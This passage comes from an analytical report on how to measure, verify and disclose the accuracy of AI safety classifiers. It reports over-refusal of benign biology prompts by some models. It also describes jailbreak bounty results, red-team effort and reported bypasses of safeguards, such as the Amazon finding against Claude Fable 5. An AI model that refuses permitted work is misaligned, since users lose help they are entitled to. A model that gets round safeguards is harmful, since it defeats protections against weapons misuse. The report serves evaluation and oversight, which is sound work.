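The developer now knows of 20 missed cases, so the detection rate can't be higher than 71%. But it could be as low as 7%, compared with 14% after the random sample, because the developer reviewed fewer of the low-scoring exchanges. Sampling by score is good at finding near misses but poor at ruling out harm that the classifier scores as clearly benign, which is the harm a developer should worry about most. Choosing some of the exchanges by the score of a second, independently built classifier would help, as long as the two classifiers miss different kinds of harm.

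### Planted test cases

A developer can also plant harmful test cases in live traffic and count how many the classifier catches. If it flags 270 of 300 planted cases, its detection rate on them is 90%. At that rate, the 50 confirmed cases in the example suggest about 56 harmful exchanges in total, with six missed, whereas the random sample allowed for 300 missed. The estimate of six is right only if real harmful exchanges are as easy to catch as the planted ones, and whoever writes the planted cases can't include kinds of misuse they haven't thought of.

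Planted cases are most useful for detecting a sudden failure. They pass through the same software as real requests, so they can expose a faulty update or configuration error within hours. They can also test the reviewers, if the reviewers don't know which cases are planted.

Each planted case should have a harmless twin that is otherwise as similar as possible. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of AI agents, planted 200 faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that read only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It couldn't have detected the faults, because it received exactly the same input for the faultless versions. When the same model read the agent's individual steps, it caught every fault and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

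### People who try to avoid detection

A classifier that stops 99% of attempts to evade it may not stop a persistent person, who can keep trying until something works and then use it again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and the service may ban the user before one works.

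The detection rate on a fixed set of known attempts is an even weaker guide to performance in use. A developer that learns of a successful attempt usually trains the classifier to catch it, so the rate rises towards 100% whether or not the classifier has improved against attempts nobody has made yet. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues consider regular testing by people essential alongside synthetic benchmarks.

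In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't mean that a new attack has an 8.5% chance of success. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they stay blocked, and has red-teamers search for new ones. A report should give the results of the reruns and the search separately, because only the search provides much evidence about what the next attacker will find.

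The result of a search depends heavily on who does it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving testers a set of harmful requests and plotting, for each tester, the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The curve indicates whether getting past the safeguards takes an afternoon or several months. The testers should be more skilled on average than the people they stand in for, with similar resources and a strong incentive to succeed, so that the hours are a cautious estimate. The developer doesn't ban testers during the main exercise, but adds the estimated time they would have lost to a ban.

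A disclosure can cover all of this in a few sentences, as in this example with invented figures: "Fourteen testers, six of them with graduate training in chemistry, spent 900 hours on version 3.2 in May 2026. They could see whether the system blocked a request, but not the classifier's score. They sent 60,000 queries and found two failures, after 35 and 80 hours. A failure is a single approach that obtains detailed answers to at least six of eight test questions."

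### Thirteen failures against two

The January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues contains unusually detailed results of this kind. Testers could earn bounties of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round, for finding a single approach that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper counts an approach as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

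The paper gives the failure rates without intervals. The table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals, a standard choice for counts of rare events.

| System | Failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
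| Final system | 1 | about 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier is more robust than the older design. Its measured failure rate is about half as high, but the intervals for the two rates overlap almost completely. Because overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, the rates should be compared directly. The 95% interval for the ratio of the exchange classifier's failure rate to the older design's runs from about 0.05 to 2. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have a 25% chance of accounting for two or fewer of the 15 failures.

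The evidence is somewhat stronger for the newer systems as a group. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, the chance of so few failures would be about 4.5%. It is therefore reasonable to believe the newer designs are better, but two failures are too few to establish this for the exchange classifier alone.

The rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Four approaches succeeded on all eight questions with the older design, and one did with the exchange classifier. If only these count as failures, the rates are 5.8 and 4.4 per million queries, and most of the difference disappears.

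### Are queries the right denominator?

Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of failures by the number of queries because testers put much more work into some systems than others, and a raw count would make the most heavily tested systems look worse. But each failure is an approach that may have taken thousands of queries to develop, and a query can be anything from a carefully written prompt to one of thousands sent by a script. If testers had doubled the number of queries by adding trivial ones, the failure rate would have halved with no change in the classifier.

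The classifier also affects which queries are counted. To exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This is sensible, but it could also exclude testers skilled enough to be refused very rarely.

Conditions also changed between systems. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, a difference that Cunningham and colleagues consider minor. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards approaches that worked on every question. They also stopped counting queries against a limited credit, which may have encouraged testers to send more.

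Hours are a closer measure of the effort an attack takes. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, about ten months of full-time work for one person, and found one failure. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the hours by counting the five-minute periods in which testers were active, a method adapted from the 2025 paper on the first classifiers. In that paper, Sharma and colleagues chose the length of the periods to match the hours testers had reported in a survey, and acknowledged that testers may have overstated them.

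Ranking the systems by the hours needed to find a failure can also give a different order than ranking them by failure rate per query. The final system had the lowest failure rate per query, but its only failure took 30 hours to find, while the one approach that got all eight questions answered with the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The best solution is to publish both totals, the number of testers and the time each failure took. Readers also need to know how many of the testers found failures and whether their approaches were related. If one person had found eight of the 13 failures by varying a single idea, the count would be closer to six independent failures, and the interval would be wider than the table's.

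Even complete counts apply only to testers of similar skill. None of the bounty testers found an approach that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Any statement that testers found no such approach should therefore describe the testers.

Red-team results also go out of date as more people try the system and share what they learn. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release and look for newly publicised methods, as real users do. In their example, the developer commits to strengthening the safeguards or restricting access before the estimated risk passes a set limit, and allows itself a month to act. OpenAI has a round-the-clock programme for responding to new findings and is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. If developers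 adopt one, readers will be able to compare failure counts from different companies more easily, since these may now use quite different definitions.

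## When has a claim been independently verified?

Most of the figures quoted so far for Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers come from the companies themselves. This is normal in the industry. Companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", said Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence in a talk summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. When a company says an outsider verified a result, the outsider may have read a summary or run a secret test, and these checks rule out very different errors.

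### Five grades of checking

| Check | Who does what | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | The developer writes, runs and scores the test | weaknesses the developer looks for | anything the developer overlooks or leaves out |
| Outside review | An outsider reads the developer's methods and results | wrong arithmetic, doubtful labels, claims that go beyond the data | results the developer did not hand over |
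| Reproduction | An outsider reruns the same test on the same data | misreported scores, software errors, an undisclosed threshold | leakage, and test items unlike real traffic |
| Replication | An outsider tests the same claim on new data | results that depended on the original items | leakage, if the new data were already public |
| Blind test | An outsider uses items the developer has never seen | leakage and tuning to the test | kinds of misuse the outsider did not think of |

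A review can be useful even if the reviewer never runs the classifier. For example, the published percentages for the nuclear classifier are enough to work out that the test had only about 80 benign prompts. But if a developer builds four test sets and shares only the results from the easiest, the reviewer has no way to know.

To reproduce an accuracy result, someone needs the test items, the exact version of the classifier and the threshold. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to report enough for others to replicate an evaluation or its methods where feasible. For a weapons classifier, this may mean giving the items to only a few trusted people. Even a perfect reproduction doesn't show whether the classifier was trained on the test items, because a classifier trained on them would score just as well the second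 time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long run blind tests of face recognition software. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have not seen and publishes the error rates of each named product. NIST tests every product on the same photographs, and no company can leave out the difficult ones. Safety classifiers could go through the same procedure. However, a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations can't run without the model, so the developer would have to give the tester both or let the tester work on the developer's premises.

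If the outside evaluator instead sends test items to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The items are then no longer secret, so the next test needs either new items or a contract that forbids the developer from using the old ones.

A higher grade of check doesn't make up for a small test. A developer's own review of every flag on 30,000 random conversations reveals far more about false alarms than a blind test on 30 benign items, although readers have to trust the developer's account of the review. A report should therefore give both the grade of the check and the four counts.

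### NNSA's part in the nuclear classifier

Anthropic wrote and ran the test, and NNSA, the US nuclear agency, checked the results, so NNSA's part was an outside review. NNSA also supplied the list of indicators and the example prompts, which is more than most reviewers contribute. This gave the classifier a better definition of harm than Anthropic could have written alone, but it also made NNSA a partner in developing the classifier.

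The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three uses of outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods and supplementing the developer's expertise. NNSA mainly supplied expertise but also confirmed the labels and scores. The published account doesn't describe an independent method.

NNSA could have run a blind test without showing Anthropic any classified material. It had already tested Claude in a secure environment, so it could have written several hundred new prompts, run the classifier on them there and published only the four counts.

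### Outside comparisons on public data

Independent comparisons of open classifiers are common because anyone can download and test one. Harsh and colleagues, of the company Domyn, ran 14 open classifiers on 79,331 texts from four public datasets, with 54.7% of the texts labelled unsafe. All 35,938 safe texts came from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, which they acknowledge could bias the results. The false positive rates therefore apply to one kind of English text and are little guide to how often a classifier would flag, for instance, a nurse's question about overdoses.

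The ranking uses detection rate, on the grounds that missed harm is worse than a false alarm. A classifier that flagged every text would have come first. Its F1 score of 0.71 would also have been higher than those of eight of the 14 real classifiers.

The main results don't include false positive rates, but a reader can calculate them:

false positive rate = (prevalence × detection rate × (1 − precision)) / ((1 − prevalence) × precision)

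The paper also prints a confusion matrix for each classifier, which gives the same rate directly. The two calculations should agree, but they do for only one of the 14 classifiers, Qwen3Guard. The table shows six of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Detection rate | False positive rate from precision | False positive rate from confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84% | 46% | 46% |
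| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% | 39% |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% | 26% |
| Llama Guard | 33% | 11% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% | 21% |

The accuracies in the paper fit the lower rates, so the error is probably in the matrices. For GPT-OSS Safeguard, the number of false alarms differs threefold between the two sets of figures. Readers can find the discrepancy only because Harsh and colleagues published both, which is a good argument for publishing the counts.

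Artificial Analysis used 7,232 prompts from three public datasets: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. Its headline score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores. This keeps ToxicChat from dominating, but one XSTest prompt then counts roughly 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. XSTest is a hand-made set of safe prompts that sound dangerous and contrasting unsafe prompts, so classifiers that handle such wording well get a higher average, even if that wording is rare in a product's traffic.

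NVIDIA partnered with Artificial Analysis on this comparison and makes several of the classifiers in it. Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently, and it published its instructions to the classifiers and its scoring method, so others can rerun the test on the open classifiers. But the article doesn't explain what the partnership involved, such as whether NVIDIA paid or had a say in the choice of datasets. The choice of datasets matters because a classifier has an advantage on a test that follows its own maker's definition of harm. One of the datasets, WildGuardTest, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes WildGuard, one of the classifiers tested.

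Instructions can also favour some classifiers. A few of the classifiers tested need the user to supply a safety policy, and Artificial Analysis wrote one for each. Its policy for Google's ShieldGemma was broader than the four categories Google advertises. A low score could therefore mean that the classifier is poor or that it was tested on a task it wasn't designed for.

Neither comparison can rule out that a classifier was trained on the test prompts, or that its developers chose the version that did best on them. This is a real possibility for Qwen3Guard, which came first in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, because a larger version of it did far worse on new prompts than on public ones in Young's study. Public datasets are good for finding weak classifiers, because a classifier that does badly even on familiar material is unlikely to do well on new attacks, but a high score on them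 is much less informative.

Also, the largest claims are about closed classifiers. Outsiders can't download the classifiers that guard Claude or ChatGPT, so they have to test the whole service with whatever access the company grants.

### The Evolv weapons scanner

Whether an outside test is independent depends on who pays for it, who chooses what to test, what access the tester gets and who can edit or block the report. The history of the Evolv Express, which scans people entering schools and stadiums, shows that a company can influence all of these and still advertise the result as independent.

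Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells the scanner as a faster alternative to metal detectors. It uses AI to tell weapons from keys and phones, so visitors don't have to empty their pockets. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, chief executive Peter George said that Evolv had the "signatures" of "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". Evolv had refused to let IPVM, a security technology research firm, test the scanner, but it did allow a test by the University of Southern Mississippi's National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4).

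NCS4 tested Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. Its report, published in March 2022, gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called the report "third party validation" by a "trusted, fully independent third party", and George cited it to investors.

IPVM obtained a second, private report through a public records request and shared material with the BBC. The public report had 25 pages and the private one 52, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. In the private version, the scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, missing them in about ten of 24 walk-throughs (42%). Evaluators wrote that it was "incapable of detecting every knife" at the setting used and recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

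By the method used earlier for the nuclear classifier, 14 detections in 24 attempts give a 95% interval of about 37% to 78%. But the interval treats the walk-throughs as unrelated, and the scanner never detected some of the knives at all. The average therefore depends heavily on which knives the testers carried. (IPVM gives the overall detection rate for knives as 53% instead of the 58% implied by the BBC's figures.)

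The public report hid the weak result in an average. According to IPVM, it combined eight assessments of weapon detection into one score of 2.7. Knives scored 1.3, so the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. The overall score then mixed weapon detection with much easier requirements, such as showing a red icon on a tablet when the connection failed, so it could stay high with almost any result for knives.

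IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* sets out how this came about:

- **Payment.** A draft contract named Evolv as the test's "sponsor". Two people familiar with the costs estimated the fee at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. The report mentioned none of this.
- **Choice of test.** Evolv drafted the scoring criteria and delivered the final version the day before the test. NCS4 encouraged it to add features that it liked to show in demonstrations.
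- **Access.** NCS4 had a working scanner, but did not test it on laptops, umbrellas and other large harmless objects known to set it off.
- **Editing.** The report went through at least 14 drafts, in which Evolv's staff used tracked changes to delete the knife score and the comments about it. They also changed a statement that large harmless objects "will" cause false alerts to "may".

Evolv and NCS4 dispute this interpretation. NCS4 told the BBC that it did not let Evolv edit the report directly and used tracked changes only to collect feedback. It told IPVM that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. Evolv said that comments from the company were standard practice, that it never asked for changes to the scores and that nobody altered them. The documents contradict its claim about requests. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete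 a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible alarm, but NCS4 kept the score.

Evolv's main defence was that publishing the weaknesses would give attackers a "blueprint", and it offered the private report to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. The argument is reasonable for the types of knife that got through, which the BBC also chose not to name. It is much weaker for the 42% figure, because a headteacher needs it to decide whether to buy the scanner and it would help an attacker very little in choosing a knife.

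NCS4 also said that its reports are neither research nor "a validation of capabilities", because the tests lack the controls that validation needs. That description may be fair, but it removes the main support for Evolv's advertising.

In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the school's weapons scanner had reportedly failed to detect. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which resulted in a "50% false alarm rate", according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announcement. This could mean that half the alarms were false or that half the screenings produced a false alarm. The denominator matters here as much as it does for a safety classifier. If half the alarms were false, staff could probably cope, but if half the visitors set off the alarm, the scanner would save little time over a metal detector.

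The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024 on two counts, one about the scanner's performance and one about the NCS4 report. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the second count, which alleged that Evolv advertised the test as independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored the luncheons. A court approved a settlement on 5 December. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations, but it may make claims about tests and their results only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It also had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

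Evolv (2024) replied that it disagreed with the allegations and had settled in order to focus on its work. It stressed that it paid no penalty, that the right to cancel covered only about 4% of its installed scanners, and that the scanner had caught guns in schools. It also said the FTC had challenged past marketing language and not the "fundamental effectiveness" of the technology. This is true in that the order lets Evolv keep selling the scanner, but the first count alleged false claims about how well it detects weapons. A few successful detections, like a few blocked prompts, also don't establish a detection rate.

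Evolv also told the BBC in 2022 that a British government body had tested the scanner. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny this. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv later changed its claims about British testing to "better reflect the process taken". A claim of outside testing is weak evidence until the tester confirms it, so the tester should publish its own account, even a short one.

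### AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators

Evaluators of AI systems have begun to write rules that would prohibit most of what happened in the Evolv test. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested the safeguards of OpenAI's models, helped write the standard and has published how it applies each part.

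| Area of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | It tests versions as close as possible to the released one, asks for a version without safety filters as well, and reports when its access was too limited. |
| Conflicts of interest | It sometimes accepts payment from companies to cover costs, but never payment that depends on the results, and it discloses its funding. |
| Control of the analysis | It chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report first and can point out confidential business information. |
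| Methods and results | It reports the tests, tools, settings and model versions, how long it had access, and the results. |
| Sensitive information | It removes dangerous details and says whether this affects the conclusions. Developers can't remove unfavourable findings. |

Verification can still be fairly independent when the developer pays for it, as long as the evaluator discloses the payment and receives it whatever the result. Charitable funding has been unpredictable and insufficient, according to Tech Policy Press, which published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund. Such a fund would weaken the link between a company's payment and its own result, but evaluators might hesitate to criticise practices shared by all the companies funding them.

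SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 to protect its tests. It keeps some tasks secret and compares models' results on these with their results on the tasks it shares. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, it may have trained on them. The comparison needs many secret tasks. If a model gets 90% of 400 shared tasks right and 84% of 100 secret ones, the difference could still be chance. SecureBio also puts marker text in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. It withholds answers from the companies and gives them only summary scores, which makes it harder to tune a model to particular tasks. Its contracts forbid training on the tests.

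To verify a claim about a classifier, the evaluator also needs to see what the classifier did. SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra, quoted earlier, count the classifier's blocks and the model's own refusals together. That total is the right measure of what a user can obtain, but it doesn't show how much harm the classifier would catch if an attacker persuaded the model to cooperate. An evaluator with access to the classifier's flags could report both.

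Evaluators adopt these rules voluntarily and report on their own compliance, so readers still depend on the evaluator's word, though they can check whether a particular report contains the promised disclosures. SecureBio also publishes its own reports or statements alongside the company's when it considers this appropriate, so that a company can't quote only the favourable findings.

The rules bind only the evaluators. SecureBio acknowledges that access varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of the tests, and that they are not obliged to act on the findings. Governments are working on the same questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published a best-practice document on third-party evaluators in July.

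### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on doubts about Anthropic's safeguards without an agreed outside test of whether they worked. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, and Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes concerns being raised in back-channel talks instead of through an established process. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide.

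News reports support most of this. Fortune (2026) describes a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, after which the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. On 12 June, Amazon's engineers also gave the Commerce Department a report on the concerns, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026).

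SecureBio's account of the deadline also differs from Fortune's. An earlier Fortune article (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. In Fortune's version, the ban on access by foreign nationals came afterwards, as a separate step. SecureBio seems to have merged the two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and not a full jailbreak. Both descriptions could fit the same discovery, because "narrow" has no agreed meaning. The method might have worked for one kind of request or for dozens, and the answers might have been useful or vague. Anthropic's bounty programme already defines a serious failure by how many of its eight set questions a method gets answered. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on a similar definition before the release, an outside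 laboratory could have tried Amazon's method on a secret list of requests and reported how many succeeded. Officials might still have acted before the result came in if the danger seemed urgent, but the result would have helped them decide when to lift the restrictions.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier meant to block the method that Amazon had reported. An outside test should measure how well the classifier blocks variants of the method that Anthropic has not seen, and how many benign security requests it blocks. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common framework for jailbreaks. The framework could settle what "narrow" means, although these companies would be helping to set the standard for judging their own products.

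SecureBio wants the government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and to protect developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and fix what the testers find. SecureBio would probably benefit from such a rule, since it sometimes sells this kind of testing, but the Fable 5 episode supports its argument that governments should choose the test before they need it. SecureBio also mentions a plan under study in Virginia that would let companies volunteer for checks by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval. Buyers would need to know whether the body behind such a seal had run a blind test or only read the company's results.

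## What do existing reporting standards and laws require?

No standard or law requires everything a reader needs to judge a safety classifier. The most detailed reporting standards cover related subjects, such as medical tests or tests of AI models on weapons knowledge. Two European laws require companies to report the errors of automated filters but let them decide what to count. In the United States, a company doesn't have to disclose its error rates, but it needs evidence for any accuracy figure it advertises.

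### STREAM, a standard for capability tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the model's abilities were drawn out, the results, the baseline for comparison, and how the results were interpreted. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only its minimum requirements.

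The standard is voluntary and applies to the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A report on a bad test can get full marks if it describes the test well enough for readers to see what is wrong with it. Only information in the report itself counts, so a company can't rely on details it published elsewhere.

Much of this would be useful for classifiers with small changes:

| STREAM criterion | Version for a safety classifier |
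|---|---|
| Number of test items | Number of harmful items and number of benign items |
| Who wrote the answer key, and how others checked it | Who labelled the items, under which policy, and how often they agreed |
| Model version tested and safeguards active | Versions of the classifier and the guarded model |
| Attempts to get round the safeguards, and the effort spent | Testers' methods, skill and hours |
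| Confidence interval and number of runs | Interval for each error rate |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Highest acceptable error rates, set before the test |

The first row shows why the criteria need changing. A capability test has only one kind of item, so reporting the total is enough. Anthropic could have fully met STREAM's criterion by reporting that it tested its nuclear classifier on 312 prompts (the total inferred earlier), without telling readers that only about 80 were benign.

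The criterion on uncertainty has a similar gap. McCaslin and colleagues leave the choice of method to the evaluator, so a report could comply by giving the textbook interval of 0% to 0% for a test that found no errors. Their sample text gives a 95% interval for a score based on ten runs of a benchmark, but doesn't specify whether the interval reflects variation between runs or between questions. The distinction matters for classifiers because most give the same verdict every time they are run on the same item, so an interval based only on variation between runs would have almost no width.

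The criteria on drawing out a model's abilities apply better to classifiers. Readers need to know how hard testers tried, because too little effort makes a model look less dangerous than it is in a capability test and makes a classifier look stronger than it is when testers try to get past it. One of STREAM's sample texts lists 47 jailbreaking techniques and 240 hours of red-team work, which would also be a good level of detail for a classifier report.

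STREAM has no criterion for false positive rates, the classifier's threshold or the separation of test items from training data. These omissions make sense for capability tests, its original purpose. A capability test has no false alarms, and leakage of test items into training data usually makes a model look more capable and therefore more dangerous, so a developer that wants to appear safe has little reason to allow it. A classifier's developer has the opposite incentive, because leakage makes the product look safer.

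### GovAI's recommendations for safeguards

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, makes seven voluntary recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), which has not been formally peer reviewed.

| Recommendations | What they involve |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with false positive rates on benign prompts. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. |
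| 3 | Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model. |
| 4 and 5 | Specify how the safeguards must strengthen as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse. Report how new findings lead to reassessment. |
| 6 and 7 | Give vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions, and add other oversight to compensate. |

The first recommendation fills the largest gap in STREAM. The third prevents a company from averaging across products with different safeguards. Suppose 90% of a model's traffic goes through an app whose classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, and 10% goes through a partner's platform whose classifier catches 60%. If harmful requests are equally common on both, the overall detection rate is 91.5%, but an attacker will use the partner's platform.

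GovAI's summary of the recommendations includes nothing on data splits, thresholds or confidence intervals. GovAI also sketches how to combine results into "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is adequately protected against different attackers. These levels could help officials who have to decide quickly, but a combined level can hide a bad result, like the overall score for Evolv's weapons scanner. Basing the level on the weakest result instead of the average would be safer.

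### What a shared benchmark can show

A benchmark of the kind GovAI recommends appeared in July 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from a team at SecureBio, tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Specialists with doctorates wrote all the prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous prompts, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the dangerous prompts and answered nearly all of the benign ones.

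The results by category also showed that, for the four models that refused dangerous prompts most often, one theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. A developer that saw only its overall score of around 95% would not know that nearly half of its model's misses came from one theme.

Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again on 2 July, weeks after the first test, with the same prompts and grading.

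| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Three of the four changed by 12 points or more, so a customer who chose between them on the May figures might have chosen differently in July. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from filters around the model, compared with none in May, so Google had apparently switched on a safeguard after release. The share of benign prompts answered changed by at most about two points for each of the four. A single report at release would not have captured these changes, which supports GovAI's recommendation to report reassessments.

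The benchmark is a limited source of error rates for classifiers. It doesn't distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a filter. Many of its benign prompts come from subjects close to the dangerous ones, so they are a poor test of how a system handles ordinary biology. With only 144 benign prompts, even a system that refused none of them could have an actual false positive rate of about 2%. Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times, but that doesn't make up for the small number of prompts.

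The right answer to a prompt can also depend on the user. Marshall and colleagues would let verified researchers get answers to 149 of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse for the public. On a service for those researchers, blocking any of the 149 would be a false positive. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on routine biology tasks and on tasks with a concealed hazard, argues that a consumer assistant and a restricted platform for verified scientists need different standards. A report therefore needs a separate result for each configuration, scored against that configuration's policy.

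Without a shared benchmark, a company can set itself a precise limit that outsiders can't check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's rule that, to be released, a system must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of questions developed with SecureBio. xAI's Grok 4.20 answered about one in five *BioTIER* prompts in May and nearly one in three in July. This doesn't show that xAI broke its rule, because the prompts are different and xAI may define "restricted" more narrowly, but the public can't check whether xAI complied. The quoted rule also doesn't limit how many benign queries the system may refuse.

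SecureBio plans to give developers *BioTIER* for testing before release. Developers could then tune their safeguards to it, so a standard based on shared benchmarks should also require testing on private prompts.

### What diagnostic medicine requires

Like a safety classifier, a medical test sorts cases into positive and negative, often for a rare condition, and false positives and false negatives can both do serious harm. Medical researchers have had a reporting standard for such tests, STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), since 2003. The current version, from 2015, has 30 items. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes better reporting in health research, publishes the checklist and asks authors to include a completed copy with their article.

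Several of these items are missing from STREAM and from the announcement of Anthropic's nuclear classifier:

| STARD item | Equivalent for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Results of the test set against the true diagnoses in a table | The four counts |
| Estimates of accuracy with their precision, such as 95% intervals | An interval for each error rate |
| Intended sample size and the reason for it | The error rate that the test was large enough to rule out |
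| Flow of participants through the study, preferably in a diagram | How many items the evaluator collected, dropped and scored |
| Severity of disease in people who have it, and other conditions in people who don't | Kinds of harmful request, and kinds of benign request that resemble them |

Other items would also be useful for safety classifiers. Researchers have to state the cut-off for a positive result, which corresponds to a classifier's threshold, and whether they set it in advance. They also have to report how they handled unclear results and whether the people who determined the true diagnosis knew the test result. For a classifier, unclear results would include disputed labels and verdicts such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial".

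A test for heart attacks will rarely give false alarms on healthy volunteers, but doctors use it on people with chest pain, many of whom have something else. Under STARD's item on other conditions, researchers who tested only healthy volunteers would have to disclose this. The equivalent for the nuclear classifier would have been a count of benign prompts by topic. Readers could then have seen whether the test included questions about wars in the news, which later set off false alarms in real traffic.

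*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extended the standard to diagnostic tests that use AI. It adds or changes 18 items, including ones on datasets and fairness. One item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers the intended use of the test and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. For a safety classifier, that would mean explaining what happens after a flag, such as a second check, a refusal or a ban.

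Neither version is sufficient for a safety classifier. Patients rarely try to fool a medical test, but some users try to get round safety classifiers and share methods online that others can reuse. A standard for safety classifiers would have to combine STARD's treatment of error rates with STREAM's criteria on attempts to get round safeguards.

### Standards for machine learning in general

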